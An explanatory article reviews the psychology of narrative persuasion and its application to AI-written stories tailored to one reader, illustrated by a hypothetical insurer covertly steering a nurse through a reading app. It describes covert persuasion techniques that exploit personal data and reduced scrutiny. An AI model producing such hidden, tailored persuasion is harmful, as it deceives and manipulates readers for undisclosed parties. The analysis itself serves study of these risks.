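# Persuasion risks of individually tailored AI-generated fiction

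## What individually tailored AI fiction is

Individually tailored AI fiction is fiction that a language model writes for one reader, using information about that reader's life. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It produces a story in response to a typed request, called a prompt. Technology companies already sell or test such stories for families, and researchers have tried them in health advice. The risk is that a company or campaign can use what it knows about a reader to build a story around a message the reader did not ask for.

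Individually tailored AI fiction consists of stories that a language model writes using data about the individual reader. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the psychology of stories, define a narrative as a connected series of events, with characters, a course in time and links of cause and effect. A personalised sales letter has no plot, so it does not qualify. The causal links matter most for persuasion, because a plot in which one choice ends well and another ends badly implies a claim about which choice is wise, even if no character states it. The definition also excludes stories by human authors, since a novelist could write for one reader on commission but could hardly write a separate story for each of a million readers in a day. Finally, it excludes children's books in which the publisher prints the child's name into a fixed text, because the story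 is otherwise the same for every child.

Real systems do not all fit this definition neatly. *Perfectly to a Tee* (2024), an experiment on stories meant to support young adults' mental health, used a language model to personalise stories that people had already written. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote stories about themselves living through an imagined event, while a model supplied the opening scene and offered short continuations. Participants accepted only 4,068 of the 23,496 continuations, so much of the final text was their own.

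### The nurse and the insurance policy

In a hypothetical case, a 47-year-old nurse works nights on a hospital ward. Her father is 80, lives alone two hours away and has fallen twice this winter. She has told a reading app all this in her sign-up answers and in the comments she types after finishing a story. An insurer pays the company behind the app to promote private care insurance, which covers home help or a nursing home in old age.

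One evening the app gives her a new story. Its heroine, Ruth, is also a ward nurse with a father who lives alone. He breaks his hip. The public care service puts him on a waiting list, and Ruth spends her days off on the motorway and starts making mistakes at work. A colleague's mother also breaks her hip, but the colleague had taken out a policy years before, and a carer arrives the following Monday. In the last scene Ruth signs a form at her kitchen table and sleeps through the night. No character gives the reader advice, and the app does not mention the insurer.

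The story would still be tailored AI fiction without the insurer, since the nurse might have asked for much the same story as a comfort. The insurer's hidden role makes this covert persuasion, an attempt to change someone's mind while concealing the purpose or the source. Whether it is also manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgment, depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers dispute.

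### From reader data to a changed belief

Tailoring starts with what the reader has disclosed, which need not be much. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) generated health stories for 31 people aged 61 to 82 from basic demographics and five answers about a health habit: what they wanted to change, how it was going, what got in the way, why they cared and what they hoped for. Anyone assessing such a system has to ask where the data came from and whether the reader provided them for this purpose.

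Next, someone has to turn the data into a prompt. Quan and colleagues did this in three stages. The model first classified the kind of support the person needed. It then picked a practical strategy for the person's main obstacle, usually from a library of 36, and finally wrote a first-person story of 300 to 375 words with that strategy as the turning point. One reader who had trouble keeping up a walking habit, for instance, got a story that turned on the "two-day rule". To produce the nurse example, an operator would only have to replace the health strategy with an insurance policy.

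The As-If Machine builds its stories in similar steps. The software condenses a participant's answers into a profile. One component writes how the event begins for that person, another predicts its effects on them, and a third combines the two into a plot. The participant sees only the opening, and the hidden plot guides the continuations. Ashkinaze and colleagues kept the policy argument out of the text so that participants would infer it from events rather than argue with it. In both systems, the researchers chose the aim. In a commercial system, a reader would want to know who chose the message and whether there is any way to find out.

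The model then writes the story, and it may do so badly or get details about the reader wrong. Two participants in one As-If Machine study complained of invented details about their lives, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died. A story in which Ruth's father had the wrong illness might put the nurse off in the same way.

Psychologists have names for the main processes involved in reading a story. Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, with attention, feeling and mental imagery all focused on its events. The nurse is transported when she pictures Ruth's kitchen and dreads the ringing phone. Identification is temporarily taking on a character's perspective and goals, as when the nurse wants what Ruth wants. Counterarguing is thinking up objections to a message while taking it in, such as wondering what the policy costs or whether the insurer would really pay by Monday. It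 is one of a group of defences called resistance, which also includes reactance, or irritation at being pushed. According to transportation theory, absorbed readers raise fewer objections. Experiments can test whether they do, and whether Ruth's likeness to the nurse adds anything.

Readers may not notice the tailoring. Quan and colleagues presented their stories as posts by older adults in online communities, and did not tell readers that a model had written them or had used the readers' answers. Of the 29 participants whose spoken comments they could analyse, 20 recognised their own habits in the stories, but only eight explicitly identified the personalisation. One reader described it as "like someone was looking at my brain at my problems".

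The chain ends with a story-consistent belief, a belief about the real world that agrees with what the story implies. The standard example comes from *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000). Students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story, adapted from a true account, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The original author wanted to describe the physiology of dying and didn't argue anything about malls or psychiatric care. But the events imply that malls are dangerous and that such patients need supervision, so Green and Brock asked the students how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out alone. For the nurse, the matching statement would be something like "people with ageing parents are wise to buy private care insurance". An experimenter would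 want to know how much her agreement changes, how long the change lasts and whether she signs up for insurance.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Asking the nurse for her opinion before and after the story would prove little, because her father might have fallen again that week, or the first question might have set her thinking. Researchers therefore recruit many people and randomly assign each person a text. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, worries about parents and everything else, so a difference in their later answers comes from the texts, apart from chance variation that statistics can estimate. The people who get the text being tested are the treatment group, and the rest are the control group.

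In their first experiment, Green and Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in the story "Murder at the Mall" thought violence was more likely than less absorbed readers did. Because absorption was not randomly assigned, it is hard to tell cause from effect. Absorption may have changed readers' beliefs, or people who already feared violence may have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked the second explanation with 50 people whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. This is evidence against the second explanation, though weaker than random assignment would have provided.

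The choice of control group decides what an experiment can show. Suppose that one group reads the tailored story about Ruth:

| What the control group reads | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A story about something else | The whole persuasive effect |
| A leaflet making the same case for insurance | What a tailored story adds to plain argument |
| A story on the same plot, tailored by a human writer | What the change of author does |
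| A generic story on the same plot, from the same model | What tailoring adds |

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two experiments, one on science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite cybersecurity with 894. In each, one control group read an expert-written story on the topic, and another used the treatment group's writing tool on an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. Neither comparison isolates the effect of tailoring. The treatment group wrote for six or seven minutes while the story readers only read, and the stories also differed in content. In the science experiment, the treatment group wrote about a 14-month wait for a specialist, while the control story was about a girl cured by a new cancer therapy.

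Studies usually report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing the gap between two groups by the SD makes results from different questionnaires comparable. Researchers usually call 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves the average person past about 58 per cent of the control group, and 0.5 SD past about 69 per cent. In the satellite experiment, support for protective policies was 0.54 SD higher in the treatment group than among readers of the expert story, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 0.39 to 0.69. Support for science funding was only 0.16 SD higher in the treatment group than among readers of the expert story. It was 0.10 SD higher than among readers of unrelated writing, but that interval included zero,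 so chance alone could explain the difference.

Other results are in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Points are easier to picture than standard deviations (SD), but the two don't convert at a fixed rate. Compared with readers of the expert story, the satellite treatment group scored 7 points higher in support for more spending and 11 points higher in opposition to a politician who proposed cuts. Both gaps are about 0.4 SD, despite the difference in points, because opinions on the politician varied more to begin with.

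The results also depend on what the questionnaire asks. The As-If Machine raised psychological closeness, or how near and relevant to one's own life a risk feels, by almost the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 SD against the expert story), but its effect on policy views was three times as large in one experiment as in the other. This suggests that a reader can feel a story is about her without changing her opinion. Quan and colleagues asked about empathy, relevance and authenticity but did not measure changes in belief or behaviour, so their study is evidence about how tailored stories feel. Ashkinaze and colleagues did measure opinions, but only immediately after the task, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

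### Products that already write stories for one user

The clearest commercial example is Storybook, a feature of Google's AI model Gemini announced in August 2025 (Yawili, 2025, *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app*). According to Google's product page, *Gemini Storybook*, a user over 18 describes a story and receives a ten-page illustrated book with narration. The data about the reader come from what the user types or uploads, which can include family photos, documents or a screenshot of a group chat. One suggested prompt turns a career change into a fantasy quest, with the new colleagues as an unfamiliar band of adventurers. Another, in Google's *Use Gemini to create illustrated storybooks* (2025), uses an uploaded résumé and photo to create a book explaining a parent's career to two small daughters.

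Meta's experimental app StoryKit builds a story with pictures, narration and music around a child, toy, setting or lesson that a parent selects (Vivek, 2026, *Suck at bedtime stories?*). Sarwar (2026), in *AI slop stories are spoiling the childhood*, complains of personalised AI-written books that older adults now give to young children. Audible's Interactive Stories series, which starts with *Dracula*, lets listeners talk with the count's servant (Bonk, 2026, *Audible thinks you want to have an AI-generated conversation*). It is a borderline case because the exchange is individual but the story does not necessarily draw on the listener's life.

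In Storybook and StoryKit, someone deliberately supplies the details, but software can also fetch them. According to Ars Technica's *Gemini can now create personalized AI images* (2026), Gemini's image generator can draw on the Google Photos library of users who opt in. A story generator could use an account in the same way, so the nurse would not have to type anything about her father.

The existence of these products is not evidence that anyone uses them to persuade readers covertly. A parent who picks the lesson for a bedtime story is choosing a message for another reader, as parents always have, and knows what the message is. The insurer's scheme, by contrast, requires a third party to set the aim without the user's knowledge. Ashkinaze and colleagues told their participants the general scenario in advance. They warn that another operator could omit that notice and use the same system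 to make a real or manufactured risk feel personal.

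## How absorption in a story reduces counterarguing

A leaflet on care insurance makes claims the nurse can dispute. She can ask what the policy costs, what it excludes and how promptly the insurer pays. The story about Ruth describes a broken hip, a waiting list and a carer who arrives on Monday. For about 25 years psychologists have argued that stories like this persuade partly because absorbed readers raise fewer objections. They have tested the idea on stories, films and adverts that people made for general audiences, so their evidence is about absorption, not AI authorship or tailoring.

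### How a plot could crowd out objections

The proposed process begins when the story narrows the reader's attention. While the nurse waits to learn whether Ruth's father will get help, she is less likely to remember the colleague whose insurer refused to pay. Green and Brock contrast this narrowing with elaboration, in which a reader weighs a message against what they already know and their thoughts spread to other facts and experiences.

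The theory also draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes a separate effort. Absorbed readers may have no attention to spare for that effort, or they may be unwilling to make it because stopping to check the plot would spoil their enjoyment. The theory allows for both explanations.

People form strong attitudes from direct experience, and a story with vivid imagery may partly imitate that experience. The nurse has never waited for a public carer to turn up, but after reading about Ruth she has something like a memory of it. The story's emotional shift from dread to relief may also hold her attention.

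Nobody in Ruth's world argues that insurance is wise, so the nurse would also have to work out the claim before she could dispute it. She may draw the general lesson anyway. Green and Appel describe an experiment by Strange and Leung that used a story about a pupil who left school early. Some readers learned beforehand that the case was not typical, but the story still changed their beliefs about why pupils drop out.

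The nurse also doesn't see any attempt to persuade her. People have reason to doubt an advert because they know what the advertiser wants, but she opened the app for entertainment. Finally, she grows attached to Ruth. A leaflet's credibility depends on who issued it, but a character can act as a source within the story, and Ruth's relief at the kitchen table works rather like a friend's recommendation.

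Absorption varies over the course of a story, however. Bezdek and Gerrig, cited by Green and Appel, used reaction times and memory tests to track film viewers' attention and found it most focused at suspenseful moments. People are presumably more likely to think of objections during slower passages.

### Three models and where they part

According to Green and Brock's transportation-imagery model, stories change beliefs through absorption. The more a story transports people, the more their beliefs should move towards it, and mental images are an important part of this effect. Raising fewer objections is only one reason absorbed people are persuaded; the story also feels like real experience, and they become attached to its characters.

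According to the elaboration likelihood model, a general theory of persuasion, people weigh arguments carefully if they have the motivation and the ability, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as trust in the speaker. Personal relevance is a strong motive for careful weighing, so a nurse with a frail father should read an insurance leaflet more closely than a student would. In *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, Slater and Rouner (2002) extended the model to entertainment that carries a message. In their version, absorption in the plot and identification with the characters remove the motive to counterargue. They also doubted that personal relevance does much to draw readers into a story, since people readily become absorbed in stories about lives quite unlike their own.

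Communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé proposed the entertainment overcoming resistance model in 2008. It matches seven kinds of resistance with different kinds of involvement. Absorption and identification should reduce counterarguing. Parasocial interaction, a sense of friendship with a character, should reduce reactance, and so should a plot that hides the intent to persuade. Identification with a character who comes to harm should weaken the belief that "it won't happen to me".

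The models' predictions differ in some cases. Suppose that the nurse is gripped by the plot but can't stand Ruth. Under the transportation-imagery model she should still be open to the message, because her openness depends on absorption. Under Moyer-Gusé's model she has fewer objections but may still feel that her own father will be fine. Or suppose that she likes Ruth and is enjoying the story when she notices that the policy gets suspiciously good treatment. Moyer-Gusé's model treats irritation separately from counterarguing and implies that the story could now backfire, whereas the extended elaboration likelihood model covers only counterarguing.

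### Green and Brock's four experiments

Green and Brock measured absorption with their Transportation Scale, which has 15 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, for totals from 15 to 105. Eleven statements fit any story, among them "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended" and "The narrative affected me emotionally". Agreeing with some of these, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", lowers the total. The other four measure how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or objects. To check the scale, Green and Brock rewrote "Murder at the Mall" so that, instead of being killed by a stranger, the little girl gets a fit of giggles from a clown blowing bubbles. The average score fell from 74 to 62.

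One of the scale's general statements is "The events in the narrative are relevant to my everyday life". Our nurse would rate a story about a ward nurse with an ageing father highly on this statement even if the story bored her. Using the full scale to test tailored stories therefore risks counting the tailoring itself as absorption.

All four experiments used undergraduates. In three of them, Green and Brock tried to change how absorbed the students became by varying the reading instructions. They told some students to imagine themselves as the main character, as an actor would, and others to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old. They told a comparison group only to pay attention.

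| Experiment | Students | Story | Instructions compared | Average absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | "Murder at the Mall" | None | About 72 |
| 2 | 69 | "Murder at the Mall" | Actor, attention, difficult words | 74, 71 and 65, not a reliable difference |
| 3 | 274 | "Murder at the Mall" | Actor, attention | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 258 | "Two Were Left" | Attention, difficult words | 64 and 59, a reliable difference |

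The manipulation of transportation failed twice. Several students in the second experiment said they had meant to look for difficult words but got caught up in the murder. The manipulation worked only in the fourth experiment, which used a milder story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe and required students to confirm that they understood their task before they began.

The usual way to measure doubt is to ask people to list their thoughts, then count those for and against the message. This failed here because students wrote things like "Horrifying" or worried about the victim's sister, and hardly anyone commented on malls or psychiatric care. In the second experiment, Green and Brock used a method they called Pinocchio circling. They gave students the story again and asked them to circle every "false note", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more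 absorbed half of the students circled 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled between 10 and 11. Students who generally enjoy hard thinking circled no more than the rest, which suggests that enjoyment of thinking had little to do with the gap.

This is the most direct evidence in the paper that absorbed readers doubt less, but it has two weaknesses. Students did the circling last, after answering the questions about beliefs and absorption, so it shows what they would criticise on a second look, not what they objected to while reading. The experiment's instructions also had not reliably changed absorption, so the two halves differed in whatever makes one person more absorbed than another.

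The fourth experiment gives better evidence of cause, but for beliefs rather than doubt. Students who read "Two Were Left" in the normal way agreed more with statements about loyalty and friendship than students who searched it for difficult words. The normal readers averaged 4.86 on a seven-point scale and the searchers 4.65, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Control students, who read an unrelated story or none, averaged 4.50. But searching for words may also have kept students from taking the story in. The searchers did slightly worse on a short memory test, and when Green and Brock adjusted for those scores, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable. It remained reliable when they adjusted instead for how many parts of the story the students mentioned. They report no false-note counts for this experiment, so the paper never shows that changing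 absorption changes doubt.

Green and Brock also told some students that the story was true and others that it was fiction. In the fourth experiment, where nearly everyone remembered which they had been told, the label made no difference to absorption or beliefs. Knowing that the story was fiction apparently did not lead readers to discount it.

### How much less resistance stories meet

*Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies. Across 15 effects from nine experiments, narratives met less resistance than non-narrative messages, by 0.213 standard deviations (d = -0.213). Across 63 effects from 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a narrative showed less resistance. The correlation was -0.131, where 0 means no relationship and -1 means a perfect inverse one.

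Both figures are small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.213 SD means that in a random pair of one story reader and one leaflet reader, the story reader would be the less resistant about 56 times in 100, against 50 if the format made no difference. The correlation between engagement and resistance is about as weak as the difference between formats, which converts to a correlation of -0.107. Differences in engagement account for under 2 per cent of the variation in resistance (the square of the correlation), and about 54 per cent of the more engaged half of an audience would fall in the less resistant half, against 50 by chance. An effect of this size might matter to an insurer with a million readers, but it is almost no help in predicting how one nurse will react.

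The experiments measured the effect of putting a message in story form, but they did not test whether absorption caused that effect. The correlations do involve engagement, but because people were not assigned to be engaged, they cannot establish that engagement was the cause. Resistance here includes anger, a sense of threatened freedom and contempt for the message as well as counterarguing. According to Green and Appel, stories kept their advantage even when the intent to persuade was obvious, which counts against the idea that the intent must be concealed.

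Individual studies can find more counterarguing among people who are more absorbed in a story. In *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010) tested Slater and Rouner's model and Moyer-Gusé's own. They showed 367 students either a television drama or a non-narrative programme about the difficulties of teenage pregnancy. Among viewers of the drama, identification was associated with less counterarguing, as both models predict, but transportation (absorption in the story) was associated with more. In the statistical model, a viewer one SD higher in transportation was 0.20 SD higher in counterarguing.

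Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that absorbed viewers may have been arguing with the characters, as people do when they shout at the screen, and their questionnaire could not separate this from arguing with the message. Neither transportation nor identification correlated reliably with counterarguing on its own. Their opposite effects appeared only when the two were analysed together, and the two measures were strongly correlated (r = 0.59), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Counterarguing also did not predict whether viewers intended to practise safe sex, the outcome the programme was meant to change.

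Viewers saw much less intent to persuade in the drama than in the openly educational programme. But those who did notice it in the drama felt more irritation, or reactance, and irritated viewers had weaker intentions to practise safe sex. In the educational programme, noticing the intent was not linked to greater irritation. If that pattern is causal, hiding the message is risky for the insurer, because a reader who sees through the story may resent it more than she would an honest advert.

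The same story can also produce opposite reactions in different audiences. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, tested a 671-word story about two working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The comparison text made the same case for public investment without characters or a plot. The story provoked more counterarguing than the plain text in a national sample of 1,747 American adults and among 297 state legislators, but not among 500 people from an online research panel. It was less absorbing than the plain text in the national sample and more absorbing in the online panel.

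Unlike the story about Ruth, the story about Alisha and Jason argues explicitly for specific policies, which gave readers a claim to dispute. The national sample as a whole counterargued more, but the story still raised support for those policies among members who had initially opposed them. A story can evidently persuade people without reducing their counterarguing.

### Why mediation does not prove cause

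Researchers usually test the process with mediation analysis, a way of estimating how much of one thing's effect on another runs through something in between. For Green and Brock's fourth experiment the path diagram is:

reading instructions → absorption → beliefs

The analyst estimates how much the instructions change absorption, then how much beliefs differ with each SD of absorption among people given the same instructions. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect. If instructions to hunt for words lowered absorption by 0.4 SD, and each SD of absorption was associated with beliefs 0.3 SD closer to the story, the indirect effect would be a shift in beliefs of 0.12 SD away from the story. Researchers conclude that absorption mediates the effect if the link between instructions and beliefs also shrinks when they control for absorption, as Green and Brock found.

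Readers were randomly assigned to hunt for words, so the instructions must have caused the drop in absorption, but random assignment doesn't show that absorption changed beliefs. Within each group, some readers became more absorbed than others for reasons the experiment didn't control. People who love dogs may get more wrapped up in a story about a boy and his dog, and they may have valued loyalty before they read it. Their absorption and their beliefs would then be correlated even if absorption had no effect. The instructions might also change beliefs in another way, such as by making readers understand the plot less well, and the calculation would still include that change in absorption's estimated effect.

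There is good evidence that such third factors exist. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) gave 152 students a story about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion. Students who had gay friends or relatives, or who knew about fraternities, were more absorbed in it. Bae found that viewers of a film about the abuse of deaf people were more absorbed if they already cared about the issue. The problem is especially awkward for tailored stories, because the details an operator builds in are often third factors themselves. A nurse whose father has fallen twice is likely to be absorbed in Ruth's story, but she is also likely to be interested in care insurance before she reads it.

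Adding counterarguing makes the chain longer:

absorption → fewer objections → story-consistent belief

Most studies measure absorption and objections in one questionnaire after the story, and Xu and colleagues point out that such data cannot show which came first. Objections could well reduce absorption instead. A reader who thinks "no insurer pays that fast" has stopped picturing Ruth's kitchen, so her objection may have ended her absorption. Green and Brock did not test whether false notes explained the link between absorption and beliefs, because their sample was too small and the effects on beliefs were too inconsistent.

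Researchers could address this by manipulating absorption directly, but that is difficult because making a story more gripping also changes it in other ways, as with the clown and the murderer. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, reviewed earlier attempts and concluded that no method reliably changed absorption while keeping everything else comparable. In some experiments, absorption changed but persuasion did not. For instance, Zwarun and Hall showed a video to people who could hear other participants' videos and saw unrelated messages pop up. These viewers were less absorbed than undisturbed viewers, but there was no corresponding change in the story's persuasive effect.

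Isberner and colleagues used a subtler method, showing readers a positive or a negative review before the story. This leaves the text unchanged, and earlier experiments had found that good reviews raise absorption. The story had a strong heroine, and the researchers measured how far readers felt in control of their own lives. The reviews affected that feeling, apparently through both transportation and identification. This is some of the better evidence that absorption plays a causal role, although praise might also make readers trust a story more, and the experiment did not measure readers' objections to a claim.

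### When a story weakens strong facts

Researchers can also study the process by varying the quality of the arguments instead of the reader's absorption. Someone who examines a message closely should find strong arguments much more persuasive than weak ones. If a story reduces scrutiny, that difference should shrink, because putting the arguments in a story would make weak ones more persuasive and strong ones less so.

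Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Strategic Storytelling*, tested this in three experiments. One used an imaginary phone called the Moonstone, which MediaPost says came in a strong version that survived a 30-foot fall and a weak version that survived only a 3-foot fall. Some people read only the facts, while others read a love story in which Amelia is badly hurt on a mountain and Dan calls for help on his Moonstone. The story made the weak phone more appealing than the facts alone did, but it made the strong phone less appealing. A repeat with 389 American adults gave similar results, according to TherapyToronto's *Study examines the usefulness of stories when trying to persuade others*.

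The third experiment involved 293 people and a fictitious flu medicine. It measured whether people would hand over their email address, which is closer to behaviour. With strong facts alone, 34 per cent agreed, but only 18 per cent did when the same facts were inside a story.

Most evidence on counterarguing relies on people reporting their objections or absorption afterward. In this study, the researchers randomly assigned both the format and the quality of the facts, and strong facts were less persuasive in a story, which a general liking for stories can't explain. The result fits well with a loss of scrutiny, but it doesn't show that absorption caused the loss, since a plot could also bury the facts among other details.

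If the insurer's policy is cheap and pays claims reliably, a plain leaflet might sell it better than Ruth's story does. Hiding the policy in a story makes most sense when readers would reject the terms if they examined them closely, so covert stories may appeal most to sellers with the weakest case. However, this is an inference from findings about phones and flu medicine, and many stories, including Ruth's, contain few facts to examine.

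Absorption doesn't always rule out careful thought, either. In *Fact versus Fiction*, Krause-Galoni and Rucker ran four main experiments on where to put the arguments in a story. When they grouped the arguments together instead of scattering them through the plot, people thought about the arguments more and were no less absorbed. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of transportation theory, in which the story takes up all of a reader's attention. It also means that an advertiser with strong facts can absorb people in a story and still get them to scrutinize those facts.

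### Do stories work by evoking memories?

In a rival account, Strange and Leung proposed that stories persuade through "remindings", links between the plot and the reader's own past or things she has seen in the media. When Ruth's phone rings at night, the nurse reading the story remembers the night her own father fell. Her memory then supports the story's lesson, and it may seem like independent evidence because it is her own. Anne Hamby and colleagues have a similar idea, retrospective reflection, in which readers recall experiences that confirm what the story implied. Green and Appel report that in Hamby's studies this reflection mediated the effect of transportation on beliefs.

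Green and Brock originally theorised that an absorbed reader is temporarily cut off from her own knowledge and experience. In the memory account, she draws on that experience selectively, because the plot determines which memories come up. Some evidence favours the memory account. When Tchernev and colleagues asked people to report their attention continuously during a narrative, those who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. Green and Appel now accept that transported readers bring in their own experiences, but hold that this happens within an overall state of absorption.

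The studies of reflection also rely on mediation analysis, so a reader who already agreed with the story might simply have more confirming memories to find. However, Hamby and colleagues had some people count numbers on the screen throughout the story and others only after it had ended. Counting throughout reduced transportation, but counting afterwards did not. A task given after the story can therefore interfere with reflection without reducing absorption, as a direct comparison of the two accounts would need to do.

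The two explanations have different implications for tailoring. If stories persuade by keeping readers from thinking about what they know, Ruth could be a fisherman in another century, as long as the story absorbed the nurse. If they persuade through memories, it helps to know which ones the nurse has. An operator who knows about her father's falls can write a scene that recalls them. The As-If Machine experiments fit the second explanation better, because closeness to the imagined event mattered more than transportation. But memories can also turn a reader against a story. Helena Bilandzic, a communication researcher, has suggested that personal experience strengthens absorption only when it agrees with the plot, and that readers whose experience contradicts the plot become critical. If the nurse's father had once waited four months for an insurer to pay, the carer who arrives on Monday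 would remind her of that wait instead.

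## How much stories change beliefs, and for how long

The insurer wants the nurse to think differently about care insurance after she closes the app, and preferably to buy a policy. Researchers usually measure four outcomes: beliefs about what is true, such as how long families wait for a public carer; attitudes, or judgements of how good or bad something is; intentions, or plans to act; and behaviour, or what people go on to do. As in the research on absorption, these studies used stories, films and broadcasts made by people for general audiences.

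*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses on the subject, published between 1997 and 2023. Averages from this literature can look contradictory because some measure a story's effect against receiving no message, while others measure it against a leaflet or lecture that makes the same case.

### Stories compared with no message

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reported correlations between encountering a story and agreeing with it: 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 63 experiments on films, television, radio drama and podcasts, whose control groups got either no message or an unrelated one. The table gives both sets of results in standard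 deviations (SD), with the correlations converted assuming equal group sizes.

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard | Rahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.47 | 0.21 |

These effects are small to medium. A shift of 0.28 SD in attitudes would put the average viewer above about 61 per cent of the control group. The two analyses differ most on behaviour, where the higher figure comes from only five samples with 978 people. Rahmani and colleagues found no reliable effect on how important people thought an issue was, or on what they thought other people do or approve of, but few studies had measured these outcomes.

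Their averages exclude studies with commercial outcomes, so the figures don't directly show whether a story can sell insurance. They also ignored the sign of an effect when the original researchers had not clearly predicted its direction, which pushes the average up. They note that stories tend to change attitudes on the particular issue in the plot, and that few experiments have found a broad change in people's values. Ruth's story might improve the nurse's opinion of care insurance without making her any keener on private provision in general.

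Stories commissioned to persuade had an average effect of 0.23 SD, and ordinary entertainment had one of 0.24 SD. Audiences evidently can absorb a message the writer didn't intend. We can't tell from this comparison whether intent helps, though, because the two kinds of study covered different topics. Researchers also tested most of the commissioned stories in the field and most of the entertainment in laboratories, where effects tend to be larger.

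### Stories compared with a plain message

The advantage of a story over a plain message is smaller and less certain. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message containing equivalent information. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies, some of them the same. Each study it pooled tested a single exposure and measured the effect immediately and at least once more, one day to six months later. Positive numbers in the table mean the story had the larger effect, and the brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

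| Outcome | Rahmani and colleagues, all times | Oschatz and Marker, immediately | Oschatz and Marker, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.01 (-0.32 to 0.34) | 0.02 (-0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (-0.11 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.44 (-0.54 to 1.43) | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.11 (-0.25 to 0.47) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | 0.14 (-0.16 to 0.44) | No data | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |
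| All outcomes | 0.23 (-0.13 to 0.60) | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |

In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, stories changed attitudes and intentions more than plain messages did at both times, and behaviour at the later one. Their effects on beliefs did not differ reliably at either time. The behaviour result comes from four studies with 932 people, and its interval only just excludes zero. Twelve of the 14 studies were about health. The intervals in the newer analysis all include zero, so it neither confirms an advantage for stories nor rules one out.

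Stories do change beliefs compared with no message at all, so the lack of an advantage here presumably means that a leaflet conveys facts about as well. Two narrower meta-analyses, which compare stories with statistics, also suggest that stories affect people's intentions more than their beliefs. In health communication, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention* found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised both the sense of risk and the intention to act. A story may therefore be more useful to an insurer who wants the nurse to request a quote than to one who wants her to know the terms.

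The advantage over a leaflet is less certain for fiction alone than the overall average suggests. In the seven studies that Oschatz and Marker could identify as using fiction, the advantage was 0.07 SD immediately and 0.08 SD later, and both intervals included zero. For true stories, the later advantage was 0.11 SD, which was statistically reliable but came from only four studies. These estimates are too close together to show that true stories work much better than fiction.

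It also isn't clear whether print works as well as film. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found a reliable effect for audio and video but not for print. In Oschatz and Marker's data, the immediate advantage was larger for print (0.23 SD) than for audio and video (0.08 SD), though chance could explain the difference. The 63 experiments behind the larger averages used only audio and video, whereas a tailored story is usually text.

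Nearly all these experiments had people read or watch an assigned message, but outside the laboratory most people would throw the leaflet away. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that they draw an audience, since participants in several studies enjoyed them more than the equivalent lecture. They couldn't test this because participants couldn't opt out of the message in any of their 14 comparisons. *The Personal is Political* (2025) used a design that combines free choice with random assignment, and found that personal accounts of abortion reached a broader audience and persuaded more than other appeals. If that holds for the nurse, Ruth's story should often be compared with no message at all, and the larger figures apply.

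### How long the change lasts

Stories' advantage over plain messages was about the same size at both times. This fits one of three possibilities Oschatz and Marker considered, that both effects fade at the same rate as newer messages replace them. The effect of stories might instead have faded faster, because absorbed readers think less about the arguments, and general theories of persuasion hold that careful thought makes a new opinion last. Or the advantage might have grown, because people go on thinking about the characters.

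However, both sides could lose much of their persuasive effect while the lead stays steady. The lead itself may also shrink. It was 0.002 SD smaller for each extra day researchers waited to measure it. Oschatz and Marker treat this as close to zero, but over their average delay of 62 days it comes to about 0.12 SD, most of the lead they found. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing different studies.

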